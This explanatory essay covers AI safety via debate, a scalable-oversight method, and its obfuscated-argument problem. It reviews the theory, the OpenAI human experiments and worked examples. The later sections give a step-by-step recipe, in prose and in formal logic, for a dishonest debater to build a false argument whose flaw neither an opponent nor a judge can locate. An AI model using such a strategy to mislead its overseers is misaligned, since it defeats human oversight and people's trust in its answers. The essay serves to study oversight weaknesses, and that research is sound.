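# Obfuscated arguments in AI safety debate, and whether theory is what limits progress

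## How debate is meant to supervise AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them, and both are trained using the judge's verdict as the reward. Much of the theoretical work since then has focused on one problem, the obfuscated argument. This is an argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate, though both know that one exists.

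### Why supervision gets harder

Developers train AI systems to behave well partly by asking people which of several outputs is best and rewarding the system accordingly. This works as long as people can tell which output is best. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work on debate at OpenAI in 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The pay gives the physicist no reason to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one that looks just as good. An AI system that knows more physics than its raters would face the same incentive.

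A second example concerns the cost of expert review. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the complexity theory of debate, describes how Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office, drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed those laws did not notice. If a language model drafted a statute, a developer who wanted to rule out such phrases would need expert lawyers to read the whole text closely, and to do the same for the next training example.

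Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a human to judge unaided. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the condition that the overseer should use far fewer resources than the system under review. Without that condition, the overseer could trivially solve the problem by redoing all of the system's work.

### The rules of the game

In the simplest version of the 2018 proposal, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and picks the winner, having been told, for example, to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss and neither benefits from hiding the other's mistakes. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to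 defend a falsehood.

The two debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. They improve by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, in which a system repeatedly plays against itself and learns from the results. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the human in most games. After training, the developer can ask the model for an answer without running a debate. Beth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, stressed in an interview with Filan (2021) that one transcript is weak evidence, because the losing side may have argued badly. The hope is that training for long enough against a capable critic gives a model an incentive to answer correctly, because correct answers should win.

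All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treated this as an empirical question and ran one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debating programs saw the full image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. That is a large gain, but the game favoured the honest side because neither program could lie about a pixel and there was no chain of reasoning in which to hide an error.

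### One debate, from the question down to a single fact

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

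In a slightly more structured version, the question is whether a traveller can take a holiday in Bali four weeks from now. Alice says yes and gives three subclaims: the flights and hotel fit the budget, the weather will be tolerable, and the passport will arrive in time. This is a decomposition, a division of a claim into subclaims that together are supposed to settle it. Bob thinks Alice is wrong and has to say which subclaim is the problem, so he picks the one about the passport.

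The debate is now only about the passport claim, not the budget or the weather. Alice breaks that claim into three parts: the expedited service takes two weeks, the traveller can apply this week, and the paperwork is complete. Bob disputes the second part because the service requires an in-person appointment. Alice answers that the local office has a free slot on Thursday. The judge checks the booking page. If Thursday is full, Bob wins the whole debate, and the judge has decided the question about Bali without comparing hotel prices.

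If Alice had written out the support for every subclaim, and the support for that support, she would have produced an argument tree. The main claim is at the top, subclaims branch below it, and the leaves at the bottom are claims that a judge can check directly. Recursive debate follows one path down this tree, taking up one disputed subclaim per round. The judge checks only the leaf at the end of that path, so the amount of checking avoided grows quickly with the size of the tree. A tree with ten subclaims under every claim and six levels of branching has a million leaves.

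The judge can decide the debate by checking one leaf, without checking the other 999,999, because Bob chooses the path to that leaf. Suppose Alice's main claim is false. If her subclaims would together establish it, at least one of them must also be false, and Bob picks that one. Alice has to support it with further subclaims, at least one of which is again false, and Bob picks again. This continues until they reach a false leaf, where the judge can see that it is false. Now suppose the main claim is true and Alice has decomposed it honestly. Every subclaim is then true, so whichever path Bob takes, he ends at a true leaf and loses.

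The debate needs two more rules for this to work. Bob must be allowed to object that the subclaims do not add up to the claim, or Alice could offer true but irrelevant subclaims. One flaw must also be enough to lose, so that Alice cannot rely on her other points after Bob refutes one. Irving and colleagues expected human judges to find this rule unnatural, since in ordinary argument a person who loses one point may still be right overall.

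Debate could narrow a dispute in the same way on professional tasks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that submits a large change to a program while a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A human can settle that by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

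In all of these examples Bob knows where to point. The argument for debate uses that knowledge at every level of the tree.

### What a limited judge can decide

To find out how far debate could reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm and used terms from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists treat this as a rough definition of "feasible". If the number of steps grows exponentially, each extra symbol in the question may double the work, which soon becomes too much for any computer.

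Three classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may be much harder. A large Sudoku is the usual example: filling in the grid is hard, checking a full grid is easy.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns belongs here.

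Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE, since a machine can try all the certificates one at a time, reusing the same memory. Most computer scientists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. P versus NP remained open at the end of 2026, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains.

A polynomial-time judge working alone can decide problems in P. With one powerful adviser who supplies certificates, the judge can also handle problems in NP. Direct judging of AI answers corresponds to this second case, since the system proposes an answer and a human checks it.

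A case from the same article shows the limits of a single adviser. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the data could add up its length. Researchers took until May 2004 to prove that no shorter trip existed, using the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. An adviser can give the judge a route, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no shorter one exists.

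A second adviser with opposite interests lets the judge test whether a route is the shortest. Alice names a route, Bob names a shorter one if it exists, and the judge compares the two lengths. If Bob is as strong as possible and still finds nothing, Alice's route is the shortest. With one adviser, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", where H is the judge's algorithm, q is the question and x is Alice's statement. With two, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", where y is Bob's statement. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the questions of this form are exactly the problems in PSPACE.

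That last step is an old theorem of complexity theory, and games help explain it. A PSPACE problem can be restated as whether the first player can force a win in a game of manageable length whose final position is easy to score. The judge could never work out the winning strategy, but the debaters can play the game, and if both play perfectly, the side with a winning strategy wins. The judge only has to check that they followed the rules and read the score, as a beginner can after watching two Go masters play.

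Irving and colleagues give a more concrete example, counting the primes below some large number. In a smaller version, there are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must divide her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and she says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right and the second is wrong, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the count for 12 to 15. She splits that into one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob challenges the claim about 14–15, so Alice has to name a prime there. She names 15, and the debate ends when the judge divides it by 3 and sees that it isn't prime.

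The debate over sixteen numbers took four splits. A debate over the number of primes below 2ⁿ takes n splits and one primality check at the end. The fastest direct counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Bob won that debate because at every split he knew which count was wrong. He can count the primes below 16 in a few seconds. If the debate were about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, he would have to count them in ranges too large for any computer to finish, and an honest Alice would have the same trouble producing the true counts. The PSPACE result avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies, and listed unlimited debaters and an error-free judge among the simplifications that better theory should remove. In *Scalable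 AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) later described the assumption of unlimited computing power as a limit on where the original framework applies, since its honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps.

Any real debater is computationally bounded, meaning it can carry out only a feasible number of steps. It is a neural network running on finite hardware, and its developer pays for every step of every training game. Faster chips do not help much when the number of steps grows exponentially. A task of 2³⁰⁰ steps, for example, has more steps than the observable universe has atoms.

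Nobody working on debate expected debaters to have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano write that they had hoped a trained model might hold compact concepts that let it answer a question quickly, even where an argument in human terms would be exponentially long. In a debate, it would then unpack only the disputed part for the judge. They came to consider this too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater is bounded, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the computing power to verify. By their analysis, debaters confined to the complexity class P take the judge no further than the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also use random numbers, so the second adviser adds very little to the first.

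The bounds need not cancel out, even though the dishonest debater is a copy of the same model and so no stronger than the honest one. In the prime-counting game, Alice needs almost no computation to invent two counts that add up to her total, but Bob has to do the counting to find out which of them is wrong.

### Completeness and soundness

Theorists judge a debate protocol, the rules that bind the debaters and the judge, by two guarantees taken from the theory of proofs. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true claim can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a dishonest debater defending a false claim does not win if the opponent plays honestly and well. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) states soundness with a small allowance for chance, requiring the honest opponent to win with overwhelming probability.

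Neither completeness nor soundness is useful alone, because a judge who accepts every claim achieves perfect completeness and one who rejects every claim achieves perfect soundness. Without completeness, training punishes a system for correct answers it cannot defend, which makes the method less useful. Without soundness, training rewards false answers, which is the outcome supervision is meant to prevent.

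The prime-counting game has both completeness and soundness if the debaters have unlimited computation. If their computation is limited, soundness is at risk whenever Bob cannot find the false count, because he must then point at random. The judge could compensate by siding with Bob whenever he insists that there is an error somewhere, but then a dishonest Bob could defeat a truthful Alice by making the same claim, and the game would lose completeness. A protocol for real systems therefore has to provide both guarantees while requiring only a feasible amount of work from the honest debater.

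Whether this matters outside the mathematics depends on how often a dishonest debater can put an honest one in Bob's position. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI ran into the problem in 2019 and 2020, in experiments with people as the debaters and judge. The remaining questions are what those experiments found, and whether the finding shows that debate research is short of theory or whether more money and staff would move it forward just as well.

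## The human experiments of 2019 and 2020

The OpenAI team tested debate using only people. Those who understood physics played the two AI debaters, and those who did not played the judge. This reproduced the gap in knowledge that debate has to overcome, while the experimenters could still look up the correct answer. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that rules that got honest answers from human experts might also work for training AI systems. If no such rules existed for people, supervising a system with superhuman expertise would probably be hard too.

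Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving did the main work in the second half of 2019. Barnes and Christiano continued in 2020 with ten other people, who took part in debates, built the software or helped design the rules. The team ran debates, looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to block them, then repeated the process. They hoped to find rules that worked even with the hardest questions and the most devious debaters. Failing that, they wanted to describe precisely a problem that would make debate impossible, at least for some kinds of question.

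### Questions, debaters and judges

In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended an answer that was clearly worse. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short, tricky problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no single decisive argument for the answer. They dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does but nobody on the team could explain why. They also avoided formal mathematics, where they were already fairly confident that debate would work.

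neorich, in *Icebergs in Baths*, a thread on a physics forum, describes one of the book's questions. Three baths are full to the brim, and an iceberg floats in each. The first iceberg contains an air bubble, the second a pocket of unfrozen water and the third a railway spike. What happens to the water level in each bath when the ice melts?

The book's answer is that the first two baths stay exactly full and the level in the third falls. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and ice weighs the same after it melts, so the meltwater fills the space that the ice took up below the surface. But the spike sinks once the ice has melted, and on the bottom it pushes aside only its own volume of water, which weighs much less than the spike.

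neorich accepted this for the second and third baths but not for the first. Air has weight, the argument went, so the bubble makes the iceberg push aside slightly more water. When the ice melts the air escapes, and the level must drop. Each step sounds right. The mistake is that the bubble also makes the iceberg bigger, so the iceberg pushes aside more of the surrounding air, and this supports exactly the weight of the air inside. A judge who had never studied physics would have little chance of finding that alone.

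Finding suitable judges took several attempts. At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The team would then compare these judges' accuracy with that of people who had no help and people who had read one explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

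The team therefore dropped the statistical comparison and set a stricter goal of having judges pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. They wanted honest debaters to have a systematic advantage, not just a small edge over a baseline. They also moved most of the testing in-house because the rules still had flaws that were easy to find.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano recruited judges through another online service, Positly, and again got poor judgments. They added a screening test and accepted only people who answered all five of its critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition excluded anyone who might already know the answer.

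The researchers also added a "question-definer" because debaters kept arguing about what a problem meant. Either debater could ask this person, who knew no more physics than the judges, about the wording. The question-definer could read other problems from the same set to learn their usual simplifications, but did not see the debate or the answer.

### The failures that had a fix

The early free-text debates went wrong because the dishonest debater could avoid the subject. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but, to avoid answering it, asked what "density varying" meant and added a question of their own. The judge could not keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

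Barnes and colleagues responded with structured debate, a version of the recursive debate in the Bali example. In each round, both debaters support their positions at the same time, with two to four claims that together fit into 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument and decides which objections to concede and which to contest. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debaters write simultaneously because whoever framed the problem first had tended to gain an advantage. In the 2019 version, the dishonest debater chose which objection to pursue, which made the test as hard as possible for the honest debater.

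This allowed arguments in which every claim is true but the claims together suggest something false. The honest debater had to attack a single claim, and none of them was wrong. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer looked better given everything both sides had said in that round. The honest debater could choose to dispute that question and explain why the implication was misleading. Barnes and Christiano also had judges decide which of two answers was better instead of whether a claim was true, because some claims, such as "the King of France is bald", have no clear truth value.

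Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice together with the air, or only the ice. The ice alone does displace more water, but this does not make the bath overflow. The bath would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they do not. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument being challenged. In principle the honest debater could explain the switch, but could not reliably do so in 250 characters to someone unfamiliar with displacement.

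The fix was cross-examination. The developer can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it cannot adapt its answer. The honest debater can ask the copy several times and show the judge any contradiction between its answers, or, if they agree, attack the part of the argument that fails under that meaning.

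Barnes told Filan how the team arrived at this. Barnes had wanted debaters to commit in advance to every claim they might need, but there were far too many to write down. Christiano mentioned this problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory and suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. The team thus used an idea from theory to fix a failure that the experiments had exposed.

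People cannot be copied, so the human experiments needed a substitute for copying debaters. In one version, a debater who received an unexpected answer could return to the point where the unclear phrase first appeared and continue the debate from there. In another, each debater had a teammate who saw the debate only up to the disputed statement and then had to answer questions about it. The teammate setup gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant.

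### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends what debate can decide in theory, from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP. A "yes" answer still has a certificate, but it may be exponentially long, so the judge could never read it all.

Suppose a dishonest debater gives a false result for a computation of 2ⁿ steps, and the computer's memory is too large to write out in the debate. The dishonest debater describes the memory at the start, midpoint and end, and the honest debater has to say which half contains the error. After two rounds, all three descriptions may be vague. Many detailed versions of the midpoint then fit the start, and many fit the end, but none fits both. The dishonest debater uses a version that fits the start if the honest debater challenges the first half, and one that fits the end if the honest debater challenges the second.

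Cross-examination removes this freedom. The honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the beginning, for any single bit of the memory at any step. The copy cannot know which half is in dispute, so its answers must either contradict each other or describe one fixed history of the computation. If that history has a false result, it contains a wrong step, and the honest debater can keep choosing the half that contains it until only that step remains. The judge can check the step because it involves few enough bits.

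Like the PSPACE result, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also worried about using cross-examination in training, because it rewards a debater for being consistent with its own saved copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

### Rules for steering and for uncertainty

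A structured debate needs a way to choose which disputed claim to discuss next. If a randomly selected debater chooses each time, the dishonest one can keep returning to the same question, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge can understand. The judge cannot choose well either, because a layperson listening to two physicists accuse each other of errors does not know which accusation to follow up.

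Barnes and Christiano required debaters to give up a small part of their score to make the choice. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is willing, that debater chooses, and if both are, one is picked at random. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, because reaching the mistake wins the debate and makes up for the lost points. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument loses points each time without finding a mistake.

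The last group of fixes dealt with probabilities. An honest debater is often uncertain, and a simple rule that rewards the better answer punishes them for admitting it. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's answer looks better whenever the claim turns out true, which is 98 times out of 100.

Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. Their rule uses logarithms to measure how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. In this example, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over a hundred such claims, the debater gains about 2 points in total and loses more than 10.

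Probabilities for separate claims can still misrepresent what a debater knows. The honest debater may be sure that claims A and B are not both true, but not know which is false. Giving each a probability of 50% would suggest a 25% chance that both are true, if the judge treats them as independent. Debaters therefore had to give each answer on the assumption that their opponent's earlier answers were true. The honest debater could then give A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of zero if A is true.

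By August 2020 the team thought the rules might be good enough. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes invited people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side. They would face trained honest debaters, whom the team offered $30 an hour, and judges would have five minutes for the final round. Barnes expected honest debaters to win if they understood the answer and had practised a little. If no dishonest strategy succeeded, the team planned to recruit more challengers or offer prizes.

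### The failure without a fix

Four months later, in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, and they had no fix. They published three examples as argument trees, about the icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

In one tree, the dishonest answer is "It speeds up". This should follow if the answer to both subquestions below it is "yes", and further subquestions support each "yes". The tree shows the honest debater's answer beside each dishonest one. A tree like this has a flaw if some answer does not follow from the answers below it, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one beside it.

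At every early branch, the flaw could be in either half of the tree. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it other than going through every node. In the discussion below their post, a reader noted that the honest debater had assigned probabilities in the tree about the ball as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false and spread the doubt equally over the parts.

The earlier fixes don't help here because they were all ways for a debater who knows where the flaw is to show it to the judge. Cross-examination forces the dishonest debater to settle every detail of the argument in advance, but this doesn't hurt a debater who has done so and doesn't know which detail is wrong. Recursion payments may even hurt the honest debater, who has to pay for each choice without knowing whether it leads towards the error.

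Barnes and colleagues had met an early case in 2019, when Barnes debated alone, playing both sides. The question was whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. Barnes was confident that without friction it had to, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt further. Bernoulli's principle assumes that no energy is lost, so friction could not explain the difference. The argument therefore had to contain a mistake, but Barnes could not find it.

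A judge might still have preferred the point about perpetual motion, which is simpler and more convincing. The team did not want to rely on that, because a judge with no knowledge of the subject is bad at comparing the overall strength of two long arguments.

The strategy also worked outside the structured format, and Barnes and Christiano gave examples from free-text debates. The dishonest side needed it less there, since it could still evade questions or pretend to misunderstand them.

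### How strong the evidence is

Neither account of this work gives success rates. The 90% in the 2019 account was a target, and Barnes and colleagues gave no measured accuracy. They abandoned the statistical comparison before it produced a result worth reporting. The 2020 account does not give the number of debates, the share that the dishonest side won or the share of those wins that came from obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano wrote that dishonest debaters could do this "often" and "frequently", and that as far as they could tell it was possible for every physics question they had studied. As evidence, they published the three dishonest trees, two partial honest trees for comparison and a few free-text debates.

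In April 2021, Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work and that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this." The team had made up a number of obfuscated arguments, looked them over and judged that a person with practice could become good at producing them. Barnes did not think this should necessarily convince other people.

The trees are good evidence that such arguments exist in ordinary language, on questions that have clear answers. It is less certain that an equally skilled opponent would fail to find the flaw, because most of the people who judged it hard to find belonged to the group that wrote the arguments. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts, Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically and would be excited to see someone try. An outside physicist might have found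 the error in the train problem within minutes, but nobody published a test of that.

The human experiments may also have understated the problem. In the same reply, Barnes suggested that people may not be naturally good at making obfuscated arguments and that AI systems could be better at it. How easy these arguments are to spot also depends on the subject. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument in mechanics might look suspicious to someone who knows that arguments from energy tend to be simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

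### Whether theory or experiment came first

Irving said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, quickly found and fixed a series of flaws in debate until the team got stuck on obfuscated arguments. He said the problem was "found first in empirics", although it is easy to write down a theoretical model of it afterwards, and that there was still no good solution. He also said the strategy won debates. This is a stronger claim than Barnes made in 2021, and neither account from the time has figures to support it.

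Barnes and Christiano gave theory more of the credit. They wrote that Irving and others had raised the general problem of computationally bounded debaters several years earlier, and Barnes told Filan that it was already in the original paper by Irving and colleagues. Barnes and Christiano said their new finding was that a dishonest person can often create this problem on purpose, in plain language, and that the result seems hard to tell from honest argument.

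The 2019 work falls between the two. Alongside the debate about the pipes, Barnes and colleagues described a formal version of what they called the long computation problem. The honest debater can prove indirectly that a string of bits with a certain property exists, but nobody knows which string it is. The dishonest debater denies this, splits all possible strings into two halves, and claims that neither half contains such a string. The honest debater has to guess which half to challenge, then guess again at every further split, and has almost no chance of reaching the string.

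By the end of 2019 the team had both a theoretical example and a practical one, but in August 2020 they still expected honest debaters to win. The theory showed that hard cases exist, but not whether a dishonest debater could produce one whenever it was needed, on a question about icebergs or trains. Attempts to do so changed the team's minds. A fuller formal model of the problem followed in 2024, in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*.

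The accounts by Irving and Barnes are therefore compatible. Theorists anticipated the general difficulty, and a small team using a physics book and paid volunteers discovered that debaters could exploit it in practice. This counts against a simple version of the claim that debate research lacks only theory, since theorists had known about the difficulty for years without learning how much it would matter. But the experiments did not point to a solution. Barnes and Christiano next proposed finding ways to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying it through debate. They thought machine-learning experiments or theoretical research would probably help more with this than further debates between people.

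## What makes an argument obfuscated, and how to build one

A good opponent can point to the mistake in an ordinary bad argument, but not in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano set four conditions for an obfuscated argument. First, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. Second, only a few steps are wrong, but they are enough to make the argument invalid. Third, the argument is so large that no simple search is likely to find a wrong step. Fourth, neither debater knows where the wrong steps are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

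All of this can be true of a company's accounts. Suppose the books list 1,024 payments, which imply a bank balance of $40,000, but the bank reports $39,100. The owner and the accountant have checked the addition, so they know somebody mistyped a payment, but they can't tell which one from the total. If they also had the bank's balance after every payment, they could compare the halfway balance with the books, see which half contained the error, and repeat. They would find it in ten comparisons. Without those balances, they have to go through the receipts.

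In the Bali example, Bob knew which subclaim was false at every level, so his search for the flaw was like the search with a full bank statement. In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but doesn't know which subclaims are false.

According to Barnes and Christiano, an AI debater could end up in this position if it uses compact concepts to answer the question quickly, but the opponent's argument is structured very differently from those concepts. The concepts then won't help it judge the individual steps. Decomposition is meant to make a problem easier, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dishonest debater splitting an easy problem into difficult or even intractable subproblems.

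The same problem can arise without an opponent. In iterated amplification, a related method, a model answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of itself. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of dividing the question that includes parts the model can't answer.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives an example from programming. A reviewer receives a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and the programmer probably can't either. The programmer need not have meant to deceive anyone.

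### A recipe for the dishonest debater

Barnes and Christiano outlined a general method for building these arguments. The debater starts with the answer they have to defend, true or not. They then look for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it needs enough substance to support the answer if the judge accepts it.

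The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. Both need support, so the debater applies the same method to each. After many repetitions, the debater may be defending a true claim. If not, they have collected many substantial false claims that they are allowed to assume, which makes it easy to defend another false claim.

The 50% figure gives the opponent the least possible information about where the flaw is. The opponent knows that the subclaim and the implication can't both be true, so if the subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, the flaw is probably in the implication. If the odds are the same in every round, an opponent who always attacks the claim more likely to be false has a 35% chance of still being on the path to the flaw after ten rounds. That chance falls to 11% if each subclaim has an 80% chance of being true, and to about 0.1% at 50%.

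The dishonest debater doesn't need to know anything the opponent doesn't. They can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where the flaw is, or even whether their answer is false.

### The recipe in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also worked through a version in formal logic, where a reader can check every case. Logicians write A ⇒ F for "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. A and F need not be related.

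Let F be a false claim, such as "2 + 2 = 5". Let A be a claim that neither debater can settle, such as "the digit of π in position 10³⁰ is odd". The dishonest debater defends F with two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If both were true, F would follow. If the digit is odd, (1) is true and (2) is false. If it is even, (1) is false and (2) is true, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So exactly one claim is false, and the debaters would have to compute the digit to find out which. No judge would accept this argument, since digits of π have no bearing on 2 + 2, so the recipe requires subclaims that are relevant and sound honest.

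To support (1), the dishonest debater picks another undecided claim, B. To support (2), they pick a third, C. This gives four claims at the second level:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

(1.1) and (1.2) together imply (1), and (2.1) and (2.2) together imply (2). Because these inferences are valid, the opponent has to find a false subclaim.

Suppose A is true. An "if" statement with a true result is always true, so (1.1) and (1.2) are both true. But A ⇒ F is false, because A is true and F is not. If C is true, (2.1) is false because it has a true condition and a false result. The condition of (2.2) is then false, so (2.2) is true. If C is false, (2.1) is true, and (2.2) is false because it has a true condition and a false result.

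Now suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, so (2.1) and (2.2) are both true. If B is true, (1.1) is false and (1.2) is true. If B is false, (1.1) is true and (1.2) is false.

| Case | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | false | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | false |
| A false, B true | false | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | false | true | true |

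Each case has exactly one false leaf. If A, B and C each have an independent 50% chance of being true, the four cases are equally likely, so each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

At the second level, the debater uses B ⇒ A in place of B so that false claims don't appear below true ones. If the debater supported A with the simpler pair B and B ⇒ A, B could be false even when A is true. In a deep tree built this way, about a third of the leaves would be false, and the opponent would soon find one. B ⇒ A is always true when A is true, and true half the time when A is false. This fits the recipe, which requires a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.

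In this construction, every false claim has exactly one false claim directly below it, and every true claim has none. The debater can continue to any depth with only one false leaf.

### The cost of searching

After ten levels, the tree has 1,024 leaves. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 512 for a 50% chance. The small number of flaws matters as much as the size of the tree. If a tenth of the leaves were false, 20 random checks would find at least one of them 88% of the time.

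Recursive debate expands only the path that the opponent chooses, so the dishonest debater writes just two claims per round, or 20 over ten rounds. Over twenty rounds they would write 40 claims, while the full tree would have more than a million leaves.

This arithmetic doesn't show that a debater can build such a tree for every question. Formal logic allows any claim to be attached to any other, but in a debate about physics, the dishonest debater has to find new claims at every level, and each must be relevant, plausible and uncertain to both debaters. Two debaters who understand mechanics well may have firm opinions on most of the claims that bear on a floating iceberg.

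In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes considered it plausible that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary propositions, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. The recipe is therefore best read as a sketch of a strategy that has been proven to work in one artificial setting.

### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano's other illustration comes from cryptography. The question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors other than itself. It does, and the honest debater can show this with a primality test, without finding the factors.

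One simple test for primes uses Fermat's theorem that dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by an odd prime n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. For RSA-2048, the same test takes about 2,000 squarings, which a laptop can do in a moment. The honest debater supports the result with a proof that the test works. In Barnes and Christiano's version, this proof has two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite (not prime).

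The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and so has no prime factors. They choose X so that both debaters think the error is equally likely to be on either side. If the honest debater challenges one side, the dishonest debater splits that range again.

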